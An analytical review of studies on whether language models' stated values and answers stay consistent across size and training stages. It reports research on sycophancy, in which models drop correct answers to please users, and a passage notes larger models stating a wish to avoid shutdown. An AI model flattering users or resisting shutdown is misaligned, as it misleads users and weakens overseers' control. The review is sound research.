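The supplement describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which suggests that its curves fall steadily. That is hard to reconcile with the ordered-trend test, which the supplement defines as counting only rising curves and which found a significant rise in 87.4% of curves. If the definitions and figures are both correct, the base model mostly preferred better versions, with small dips along the way. This is still an inference from summary statistics. Comparing the tiers directly would show which way the base model leans, but the researchers did not report that result for it because they could not get the necessary GPUs.

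Scoring the hybrid by log-probability as well would show how much of the 69-point gap comes from the scoring method. The supplement defines a resampling check for whether a curve's dips exceed sampling noise, but its results tables don't report it.

### Would a mixture of personas fail this test?

In their slides, Ajayi and colleagues write that the GLM-4.5 result strongly supports the view of base models as mixtures of many personas, from which post-training selects. The result fits that view, but a simple mixture would not produce it. Suppose a base model answers as persona k with probability wₖ, and that persona picks tier t over the fixed statement with probability pₖ(t). The model's overall win rate is

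P(t) = w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + … + wₙpₙ(t).

If every persona is more likely to choose a better tier, every term rises with t, so the sum does too. A mixture of coherent personas would therefore pass strict monotonicity no matter how much the personas disagreed about the fixed statement. In the three-way cycle described earlier, by contrast, coherent personas who ranked the outcomes differently produced an incoherent mixture.

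The mixture can still fail in two ways. First, the wording of a tier can change which persona answers. Suppose one persona's win rates at tiers 5, 6 and 7 are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and another's are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. With equal weights, the model's win rates are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. If the wording of tier 7 raises the first persona's weight to 70%, the model's win rate there drops to 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.45, which is lower than at tier 6. Post-training that kept the persona constant would remove this dip.

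The personas could also disagree about which tier is better. That is plausible for politics, the subject of 29 of the 100 ladders, because a stronger version of a policy is an improvement only to someone who likes the policy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 approved their order, so the order scored as correct reflects the judgment of two post-trained assistants. Another assistant is more likely to share that judgment than are the varied writers a base model can imitate.

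Scores by subject give the persona account some support. Across the nine configurations without reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion, compared with 68% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. The evidence is thin because there are only three ladders on personal freedom, one on religion and four on life and species, and eight of the nine configurations were post-trained.

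### Models of different sizes

The GPT-5.4 series is the closest the experiment comes to a test of size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes Nano as the smallest version and Mini as smaller than the standard model, but gives no parameter counts. Ability does rise steadily across the series, as measured by scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Correct order within a ladder, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on |
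|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 82.8% | 95.8% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 88.0% | 98.4% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 99.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini scores higher than the larger model on strict monotonicity in both modes. On the simpler task of choosing the better of two tiers from the same ladder, accuracy rises with size, though all three models are close to the maximum. This slight advantage for the more capable models in the series does not reliably extend to choices between a tier and an unrelated alternative.

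Two much smaller models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Ministral 3B, score 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning. Both scores are well above the full GPT-5.4's score without reasoning and level with its score with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence is not mainly a matter of parameter count, though they say these results are not decisive. The results count against a simple rule that bigger models are more coherent, but they do not rule out an effect of size when training is held fixed.

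The researchers conjecture that Mini beats the full GPT-5.4 because distillation may make a student model's values more coherent. A student trained on a teacher's outputs might learn the teacher's settled preferences without the less consistent habits that come from pretraining text. But OpenAI's announcement does not mention distillation. If Nano and Mini are both distilled, the conjecture also has to explain why Nano scores lowest of the three when reasoning is off.

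Ministral 3B is a better-documented case, since Mistral pruned and distilled it from a 24-billion-parameter parent. *Ministral 3* reports that Mistral also used a second, stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, during instruction tuning. It also reports that students scored higher on benchmarks with a post-trained teacher than with a pretrained one, even when the students were still in pretraining. A small model distilled this way could therefore pick up an assistant's habits before its own post-training begins. Whether it picks up coherent preferences is untested, and a score of 58.2% can't show this without an undistilled model of the same size for comparison. The GLM-4.5 hybrid also learned from the outputs of other models, its own experts, so distillation may have contributed to its high score too.

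### Letting a model reason first

Turning reasoning on changed strict monotonicity scores by up to 33 points, though it doesn't alter a model's size or training. Among the six models tested with and without reasoning, the score rose by 32.9 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20.2 for Mini, 17.3 for the full GPT-5.4, 4.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. It fell by 8.8 for the GLM-4.5 hybrid. Nano with reasoning scores higher than the full GPT-5.4 without it.

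The ordered-trend score fell in all six models when reasoning was on, from 82.3% to 70.0% for Mini. This may be because reasoning makes a model favor one side of a comparison so strongly that all seven tiers win or all seven lose. The resulting flat curve passes strict monotonicity but shows no trend, so some of the gain in the main score may come from ties.

Flat curves alone can't explain Nano's improvement. With reasoning on, 23.2% of its curves lack a significant rise. Even if all of those passed, 35.0% of its curves both rose and passed, more than the 25.3% that passed in total without reasoning. The same calculation doesn't rule out this explanation for Mini or the full GPT-5.4.

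Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out an existing order rather than creating one. As evidence, they cite the subjects where it helped. With reasoning, the full GPT-5.4's strict monotonicity rose from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The religion figure comes from a single ladder and 30 curves, so a few unusual statements could account for it. The pattern across the three GPT-5.4 models is the opposite, since Nano, the least coherent, gained the most.

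## Base and chat models on value questions

In the GLM-4.5 pair, post-training made choices look more orderly. An earlier paper on moral and political questions, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), by Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang of Stanford University, found that base models generally answered more consistently than the chat models built from them. These results may not conflict, because the two experiments treat answers near 50–50 in opposite ways.

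### Four kinds of consistency

The Stanford researchers had GPT-4 list controversial topics, such as abortion and gun control, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving and national parks, for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. GPT-4 then wrote roughly four yes-or-no questions per topic, and paraphrased and translated each one. The full set has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics without the translations. Outside annotators judged only 69% of the German, Chinese and Japanese paraphrase sets equivalent, so some inconsistency in those languages may come from the wording.

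The researchers coded every answer as supporting or opposing the topic and compared answers in four ways:

- across paraphrases of one question;
- across different questions on one topic;
- between multiple-choice answers and open-ended arguments;
- across languages.

Someone with a stable opinion should give the same answer when a question is paraphrased, but need not give the same answer to every question on a topic. The five euthanasia questions ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, whether people have a right to decide how they die, whether it could be misused, and whether legalizing it could start a slippery slope. Someone could sensibly say yes to all five, which would be coded as three answers for euthanasia and two against. The questions on women's rights, by contrast, all point the same way. The researchers acknowledge that questions are more alike on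 some topics than on others, and that this may account for some of the inconsistency they measured.

The three main pairs of base and chat models were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to each option letter as the next token. They also surveyed 165 people on the controversial American topics, and 84 answered related questions on one topic while 81 answered paraphrases.

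### Steady base models, uneven assistants

On a scale where 0 means identical answers to every question on a topic and about 0.46 means a complete reversal, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.12 as a base model and 0.19 as a chat model, while people averaged 0.29. The base model was about equally consistent on every topic. The chat model was very consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia, and people were also more consistent on some topics than on others.

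People were less inconsistent than their score of 0.29 suggests. They could answer only yes or no, so any change of answer counted as a complete reversal. One dissenting answer out of five gives a person a score of about 0.27, so 0.29 amounts to little more than one such answer per topic. Moore and colleagues say they probably overestimated human inconsistency. When they used entropy, which counts only each model's favored answers, the gap between models and people shrank.

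The experiment does not test the effect of size. Most of the smaller models favored an option because of its position in the list, and some could not format their answers properly, so the researchers largely set them aside. They suggest that larger models may be more consistent, because earlier studies had found inconsistency mainly in small ones, but this compares studies that used different questions. They also could not tell which part of post-training caused the difference between base models and their chat versions, because the developers had not released their fine-tuning data.

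The base and chat models also saw different prompts. The base models needed a worked example to answer in the right format, and the example was "Is this a question?" with the answer "yes". Models in the study already tended to answer yes, and a model that always answers yes is perfectly consistent across paraphrases. The researchers found that overall scores changed little when they kept only questions where yes meant support. The tendency to answer yes is therefore unlikely to have caused inconsistency within topics, but a base model that copied the example's answer could still have scored higher on consistency across paraphrases.

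### Why hedged answers look consistent

The score is built on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 split and 0 for a certain answer. For two answers P and P′ with average M,

JS(P, P′) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(P′).

Suppose a model supports euthanasia with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. The average is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each answer has an entropy of about 0.993 bits, so the divergence is about 0.007 bits. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 instead, each answer has an entropy of about 0.286 bits and the divergence is about 0.71 bits. The favored answer flips in both cases, but the more decisive model scores about a hundred times worse.

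The published scale averages each answer's distance from a central distribution, and its stated maximum of 0.46 matches the square root of the divergence calculated with natural logarithms. On that scale, the hedged reversal scores about 0.04 and the decisive one about 0.38, a smaller but still roughly tenfold difference.

An average of 0.12 can therefore describe very different models. A model would score about 0.12 if it supported the topic with probability 0.67 on half of the questions and 0.33 on the other half, often changing sides. A model that supported the topic with probability 0.95 on one question and 0.70 on another would also score 0.12, without ever changing sides. The flat profile of the Llama 3 base model fits the hedging explanation, since a model that stays near 50–50 scores low on every topic, including those where the questions push toward different answers.

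The researchers chose this property to distinguish a model that is equally unsure every time from one that is certain of opposite answers on different occasions. Entropy over the favored answers treats the two alike. Their choice is right for some purposes. A model that always gives even odds on euthanasia is consistent in a real sense, though a user who samples one answer is equally likely to get either. But this consistency is weak evidence of an opinion, and a score that rewards it cannot show whether post-training made opinions less orderly or only more strongly expressed.

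### The same change under two scores

Post-training could raise the score just by pushing each probability away from 0.5, without changing which side it favors. For example, a base model might support a topic with probability 0.6 on three questions and 0.4 on the other two, for a score of about 0.07. If post-training moves these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the score rises to about 0.36.

Greater decisiveness would usually help a model pass the graded-choice test, because sharper answers flatten many of the small dips that make a curve fail strict monotonicity. It could therefore explain both GLM-4.5's jump from 10% to 80% and Llama 3's fall in consistency.

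This reconciliation is a conjecture, because neither experiment reports how decisive its sibling models were on the other's questions. The Llama and Yi chat models date from 2023 and 2024, before heavy outcome-based reinforcement learning became common, while the GLM-4.5 hybrid had a good deal of it. The subjects also differed. One experiment covered opinions on policy, and the other covered choices such as making a person happier or rescuing an alligator. The results are similar in one respect, since Ajayi and colleagues found lower scores on religion and personal freedom than on saving lives, and the chat models also did worse on contested topics.

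### A score that corrects for decisiveness

A fairer comparison would ask whether a model's answers lean the same way, whatever their strength. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model supports the topic on question i. One simple score, which might be called net lean, is

L = |Σ(pᵢ − ½)| / Σ|pᵢ − ½|.

It equals 1 if every answer favors the same side and 0 if the leanings cancel out. Increasing every probability's distance from ½ by the same factor does not change it. The next table shows both scores for invented answers.

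| Probability of supporting the topic, by question | Inconsistency, published scale (lower is better) | Net lean (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.70 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.6 |

The fourth and last rows show that the divergence can reverse a ranking. The hedged model splits three to two and the decisive model splits four to one, yet the hedged model scores better on the published scale.

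When every probability is close to 0.5, tiny differences decide net lean, so researchers should report the average distance from 0.5 alongside it. They would also need a baseline for chance, since a model that took sides at random on five questions, with equal confidence on each, would average about 0.38. They would need to choose the questions carefully too, because net lean still gives a lower score to someone who thinks euthanasia is both acceptable and open to misuse. Moore and colleagues have released their dataset and code, so this comparison should be easy to run on the same sibling pairs.

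Another way around the problem is to use correlations between answers, which don't change when a model pulls all of its answers toward the middle by the same factor. Psychologists have found that people who prize one value tend to prize certain others and care less about the rest. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, a 2025 conference paper, used correlations to test whether a model's answers within one session show the same pattern. With standard prompts, they did not. However, the test checks for a humanlike arrangement of values, and a model could have stable values that are arranged differently.

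### What base models already hold

If base models hedge, the hedging may reflect something they have learned about people. Americans disagree about euthanasia, and a model that gives it 55% support could be giving a fair estimate of what a random American would say. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses, to test how well models predict human behavior. They measured how much probability a model gave to each response a participant actually made.

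Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families and at every size. The average effect was small, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The gap has grown in recent releases. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

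Binz and colleagues also found that, in experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models picked the human's actual choice less often than base models did. If post-training only sharpened the base model's answers, making them more extreme, its favored answers would stay the same and so would this accuracy. Post-training therefore changes some of the answers that models favor, at least in psychology experiments, and greater decisiveness cannot be the whole difference between base and post-trained siblings. But the measure is resemblance to people, who are often inconsistent, so a model could become more coherent by moving away from human answers. In reasoning tasks, where the gap was among the largest, Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training replaces human biases with correct answers.

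One of their results seems to conflict with the idea that a base model can simulate a person simply from a description. When they added facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, predictions hardly changed (d between −0.02 and 0.02), possibly because each transcript already contained the person's earlier responses, which may reveal more about the next response than these facts do.

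Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found a better way to draw personas out of base models, using the opinions of countries and political groups. They turned survey questions into claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'", which a model can mark true or false. The procedure then works as follows:

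1. A program marks a set of claims about one group at random.
2. The base model estimates how probable each mark is, given all the others. The more predictable the marks are from one another, the higher the set's coherence score.
3. The program changes marks and keeps the changes that raise the score, occasionally accepting a worse one early on so that it doesn't get stuck.
4. After several runs from different starting points, it keeps the highest-scoring set.
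5. The instruction-tuned sibling receives those marked claims as examples and answers new questions about the same group.

The marks agreed with real surveys, even though no person supplies any answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, they matched the majority view on 89% of claims for Democrats, 90% for Republicans and 76% for independents. Across 13 countries, the figure ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. This is the most direct evidence so far that a base model contains orderly sets of opinions belonging to different groups. The search looks for coherence, so a coherent set was expected, but it does not reward agreement with surveys.

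The examples also improved accuracy. On a set of global opinion surveys, the Llama 3.1 70B chat model was right 63.9% of the time without examples, 71.2% with examples taken from real survey results and 71.7% with the base model's own marks. When Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the marks to make them less coherent but equally accurate, performance fell. They report a loss of about eight points on both the global surveys and a set of American ones, but their detailed results for the global surveys show 67.0% with scrambled marks, a loss of under five points. Either way, in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, coherence among the examples had an effect beyond their accuracy.

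Another test in the same study is evidence against hedging as the only explanation for base models' consistency. The researchers asked about each option of a two-option question separately. A stable model marks exactly one option true, so a model that always agrees fails, and its confidence in each answer does not matter. On the global surveys, the Llama 3.1 70B base model was highly stable without any examples, although it was right only 54.3% of the time. Many of its consistent answers were therefore wrong. This is one model on one dataset, but it suggests that some of the consistency Moore and colleagues measured in base models was real.

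The study is more informative about size than the earlier one because Mahbub and colleagues ran the whole procedure at two sizes in each of three model families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 and 30 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). A base model always supplied the marks, and an instruction-tuned model gave the final answers. On the global surveys, only Llama 3.1 70B gained as much from its own marks as from real survey answers; the others gained roughly half to two-thirds as much. Olmo 3 7B did worse with its own marks than with no examples on three of four datasets. But on a test of which reply a given type of user would prefer, the smaller model in every family gained more from the method than the larger one.

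The base model and the chat model changed size together, so a weak result could come from poor marks or from a chat model that used good marks poorly. The same chat model also received real survey answers as examples, and on the global surveys that comparison suggests the problem was the smaller base models' marks. Those base models may have held less orderly opinions, or they may have known less about opinion in Jordan or Nigeria. Giving a small base model's marks to a large chat model, and a large base model's marks to a small chat model, would separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the chat model. Telling disorder from ignorance would also require the coherence score and survey accuracy of the base models' marks at both sizes.

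## Experiments that varied size and tuning separately

Some of the most complete experiments varying both model size and training stage measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the person asking. A consistent model would give a conservative and a liberal the same answer about gun control, so sycophancy makes a model inconsistent across contexts. The first of these experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are long obsolete, and the results conflict on whether base models are sycophantic at all.

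### Do base models agree with the user?

In the 2022 paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write test questions about many behaviors. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with between 0 and 1,000 steps of RLHF. The models with 0 steps were base models, so the experiment covered the base and preference-optimization columns of the grid, but it had no separate instruction-tuning stage.

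In the sycophancy test, the prompt introduces a user, such as a researcher named Alice who thinks her field is making remarkable progress, and then asks whether the model agrees with a claim on that subject. Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size, while the number of RLHF steps made little difference. The large base models already strongly preferred the user's answer.

Some other behaviors changed with both model size and RLHF. Without any RLHF, the models with 22 and 52 billion parameters chose self-preserving answers about 60% of the time, while smaller ones stayed near 50%. More RLHF strengthened the models' stated desire to avoid shutdown and some of their political views. Sycophancy increased with size rather than RLHF, so larger models' answers depended more on who was asking. Mazeika and colleagues later reported the opposite trend with size for preferences.

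The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of the same question sets on OpenAI's models in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The base model davinci, with 175 billion parameters, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and the newer base model davinci-002 did so 53.5% of the time. Leo Gao of OpenAI got 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, had agreed more than 90% of the time in an earlier run.

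A simple conversion makes these percentages easier to interpret. Suppose a model copies the user's answer on a share d of the questions and follows its own view on the rest. If users happen to share that view half of the time, the agreement rate is

s = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2s − 1.

Agreement of 53.7% then means the model copies on about 7% of questions, and 93% means it copies on 86%. A rate of 50% is not evidence of settled opinions, because a model that answers at random also scores 50%.

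Readers of the post proposed several explanations for the disagreement with Anthropic's results, most of which failed to explain it. One of the Anthropic authors suspected that the difference came from scoring. His team had counted the questions on which the user's answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities of the user's answers. A model that gives the user's answer a probability of 0.55 on every question scores 55% by averaging and 100% by counting. But when nostalgebraist redid the analysis by counting, the results were very similar.

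Anthropic's prompts also ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which the OpenAI test left out. Adding them moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Another reader asked whether Anthropic's models with 0 steps had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, and Perez replied that they had not. The topics don't explain the gap either, since Anthropic's models showed the same trends on political questions and on the research questions in nostalgebraist's test.

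The remaining possible explanations are the models themselves and the text they learned from. Perez and colleagues had suggested that models learn to agree from online discussions among people with similar views. One commenter noted that people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others, so a base model's behavior could depend heavily on its data. Neither company had published its pretraining data, so outsiders could not check this.

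Google's models behaved more like Anthropic's. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on three of Anthropic's question sets, with and without instruction tuning. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised agreement at every size, including by 26.0% at 8 billion. In these models, larger size and instruction tuning each made answers less consistent across users.

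The size effect may partly reflect comprehension, since a model has to work out the user's opinion before it can copy it. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches that opinion.

### Instruction data inside pretraining

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured sycophancy at 741 published checkpoints from 30 lineages of open models, each running from a base model's early pretraining to a released model. They showed each model a short story and wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The score is the probability that the model changes its verdict after the user disagrees, minus the probability that it does so after a neutral remark.

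Olmo 3 7B's score rose from 0.24 at the end of the first phase of pretraining to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the next phase, which includes instruction data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way to users at its first available checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B's score stayed low until instruction tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

Base models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in how readily they give in, and in Olmo 3 the change coincided with new data. Different pretraining text probably best explains the dispute over Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models too, though this is an inference from newer models.

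Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, repeated Anthropic's opinion test on three open model families at each stage of training. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the user.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference optimization | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
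| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

By the earlier conversion, these base models copy the user on about 43% of questions, compared with 7% for davinci, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues averaged three subjects and had another model judge the written answers, leaving out any without a clear stance, while nostalgebraist used one subject and read probabilities directly. Still, a pure size effect would produce the opposite gap.

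These three models are close in size, so the experiment compares training stages but provides little evidence about the effect of size. Most of SmolLM3's rise came during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning that uses a smaller, higher-quality mix of data. Olmo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came with the final stage of outcome-based reinforcement learning.

Another of their tests gave the opposite result. When a user disputed a correct answer in mathematics or medicine, the base models switched to a wrong answer 59% to 78% of the time. In all three families, the instruction-tuned checkpoints did so less often than their base models, at 51% to 61%. In SmolLM3, however, mid-training lowered the rate to 24.5%, and instruction tuning then raised it to 53.4%. So whether training beyond the base model makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the kind of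 sycophancy.

Whether post-training raises or lowers sycophancy can also depend on the base model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that preference optimization raises sycophancy when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward replies. Suppose a base model agrees with the user in 60% of its replies. Training will push agreement up if 75% of its best-rewarded replies agree, and down if only 50% do. The same reward model could therefore raise sycophancy in a small base model and lower it in a large one, if the large one writes more convincing corrections.

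Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found similarly mixed effects within one system. As they selected replies more strongly with the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Across 29 of the lineages that Huang and Cai followed, the score changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the release, rising in some and falling in others. Post-training had a larger effect on which questions a model gave way on under pressure. For six released models, they tried to predict that pattern from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. Using the model's own checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error, compared with at most 15% for the base model.

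### Stability when the wording changes

Sycophantic models change their answers depending on who is asking. A more basic kind of consistency is answering a question correctly even when it is reworded. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and BLOOM, an open family from the BigScience collaboration. They call increasing parameters, data or computation "scaling up", and later training such as instruction tuning and RLHF "shaping up".

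In each of nine pairs of models, the two models had the same pretraining and differed only in post-training. Six pairs were BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and three were Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. Unlike later families, each family used about the same amount of training data at every size. Meta trained every Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, and every BLOOM model was trained on 350 to 366 billion, so comparing sizes within a family comes close to isolating the effect of parameter count.

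The tuning was less uniform. The tuned BLOOM models had only instruction tuning, on 0.5 to 8.4 billion tokens depending on model size, while the Llama 2 chat models went through RLHF and safety training. The GPT series is less useful for separating the effects of size and tuning because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its later models.

Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and everyday text processing. They wrote each question in 15 natural ways and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Their stability score for correct answers is

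s = ½ [ P(correct again | correct) + P(not correct again | not correct) ],

where "again" means the same question under another randomly chosen prompt. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, with its successes scattered at random across prompts. Then s = ½ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, the lowest possible value. If it instead gets 80% of the questions right under every prompt and the rest wrong under every prompt, s = 1. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't raise the score. However, two different wrong answers count as stable, so the score measures consistency of success more than consistency of content.

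Both scaling and shaping made models more stable when the wording of a question changed. Among the shaped models, the most powerful in each family (GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and the tuned 176-billion-parameter BLOOM) were the most stable. The difference in stability between raw and shaped models was large in the GPT family and smaller in LLaMA. Even the shaped models had groups of questions, some of them easy, where the wording changed the result.

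The paper's title refers to the growth in wrong answers. Shaped models avoided questions much less often than raw ones and gave wrong answers much more often. Among raw models, the share of wrong answers also rose considerably with scale. When raw models avoided a question, though, it was seldom out of caution. They mostly produced text that wasn't an answer. Part of the apparent loss of reliability therefore comes from models answering on topic more often, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

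The result is a model that succeeds and fails more predictably across wordings but is also more often confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues plotted avoidance and wrong answers against training compute, separately for raw and shaped models, but did not do the same for stability. Their results therefore support two separate effects on stability but don't show whether shaping helps large models more than small ones. They later collected examples of prompt sensitivity in OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These hand-picked examples show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

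### Firm answers and resistance to pressure

A model can stay with its answer because the wording or the user has little influence on it, or because it favors the answer too strongly for that influence to change it. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separated these two causes in the closest modern equivalent of the full grid. It tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of base and tuned models of the same size.

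Each question had a true answer and a plausible false one. The researchers kept questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then added a sentence favoring the false answer. It might cite an expert, a stranger or a majority, state the user's own belief, or offer a bribe. They define the model's margin as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

The model flips if the pressure lowers the margin by more than its starting value. For example, a model with a starting margin of 2 flips when pressure lowers the margin by 3, but a model with a starting margin of 12 does not flip when pressure lowers it by 6.

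Instruction tuning (here, each developer's whole post-training process) raised the median margin by 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the true answer by about 47,000. The share of flips on identical questions fell from 23.3% to 16.3% because the tuned models were more decisive. They were not detectably harder to influence. Pressure moved them further than the base models in absolute terms, and about as far relative to each model's own spread of margins.

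Size and tuning also acted together. The next table gives the median change in each quantity from the smallest to the largest model within a family. Because the figures are medians, the first two rows need not add up to the third.

| Effect of going from the smallest to the largest model | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before pressure | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Resistance to pressure | −0.85 | +1.44 |
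| Margin left after pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

Among tuned models, larger ones flipped clearly less often. Among base models, the flip rate showed no significant trend with size, although the larger model had the higher margin in 81% of comparisons. Someone who looked only at base models' answers would conclude that scale had almost no effect.

Tuning made some small models less robust. When each model was measured by its most damaging type of pressure, the tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. When De Marez and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same average margin and resistance in a simulation, about 80% of the interaction between size and tuning disappeared.

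This is good evidence for a joint effect, but the paired comparisons use only 87 distinct questions. Developers may also tune their small models differently, as Alibaba did when it trained the smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones, so the reversal at small sizes could come from the tuning method as well as from the parameter count.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, extended the comparison to 72 billion parameters. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion and of Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 7 to 72 billion. In the base models, the margin between the top answer and its nearest rival grew little with size. Under a plain prompt, the Llama 70B base model had a margin of 3.5 on the logarithmic scale, or odds of about 33 to 1, while the tuned 8B model had a margin of 5.0, or about 148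 to 1. Margins in the other grid's base models grew with size, but that comparison began with models as small as 0.3 billion parameters, and much of the gain may come below 7 billion.

When a user and a professor each suggested an answer, larger models gave the professor's answer relatively more weight than smaller models did. This happened in both base and tuned models, so Yao and colleagues attribute it to pretraining at scale.

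Substantially discounting an unreliable source required both size and tuning. No base model of any size gave noticeably less weight to a stranger described as almost always wrong than to a sentence that merely mentioned the answer. The tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model discounted the stranger by only 0.2 under a chat prompt, while the tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters did so by 3.6 to 4.3.

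Tuning also made models less consistent when users challenged their answers. In a second experiment, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained model dropped them more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. When the user instead named a wrong answer, the tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

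Huang and Cai, by contrast, found that many base models abandoned the initial verdicts in conversation. Huang and Cai had written those verdicts themselves, however, and a model may more easily abandon a verdict it did not generate. At the end of its first pretraining phase, Olmo 3 7B had an average probability of 0.46 of changing the supplied verdict, even after a neutral remark.

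## One base model, several kinds of post-training

Most of the studies so far compare a base model with the models its developer built from it, so they rarely show which part of post-training made the difference. Two research groups avoided this problem by post-training the same base models themselves, using different data or methods, and then measuring the opinions the models expressed.

### Instruction data and the first few hundred steps

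In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They instruction-tuned the models on either WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times in free text. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates by topic. On 25,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time.

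They describe each change with two numbers:

- *Drift magnitude* is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start.
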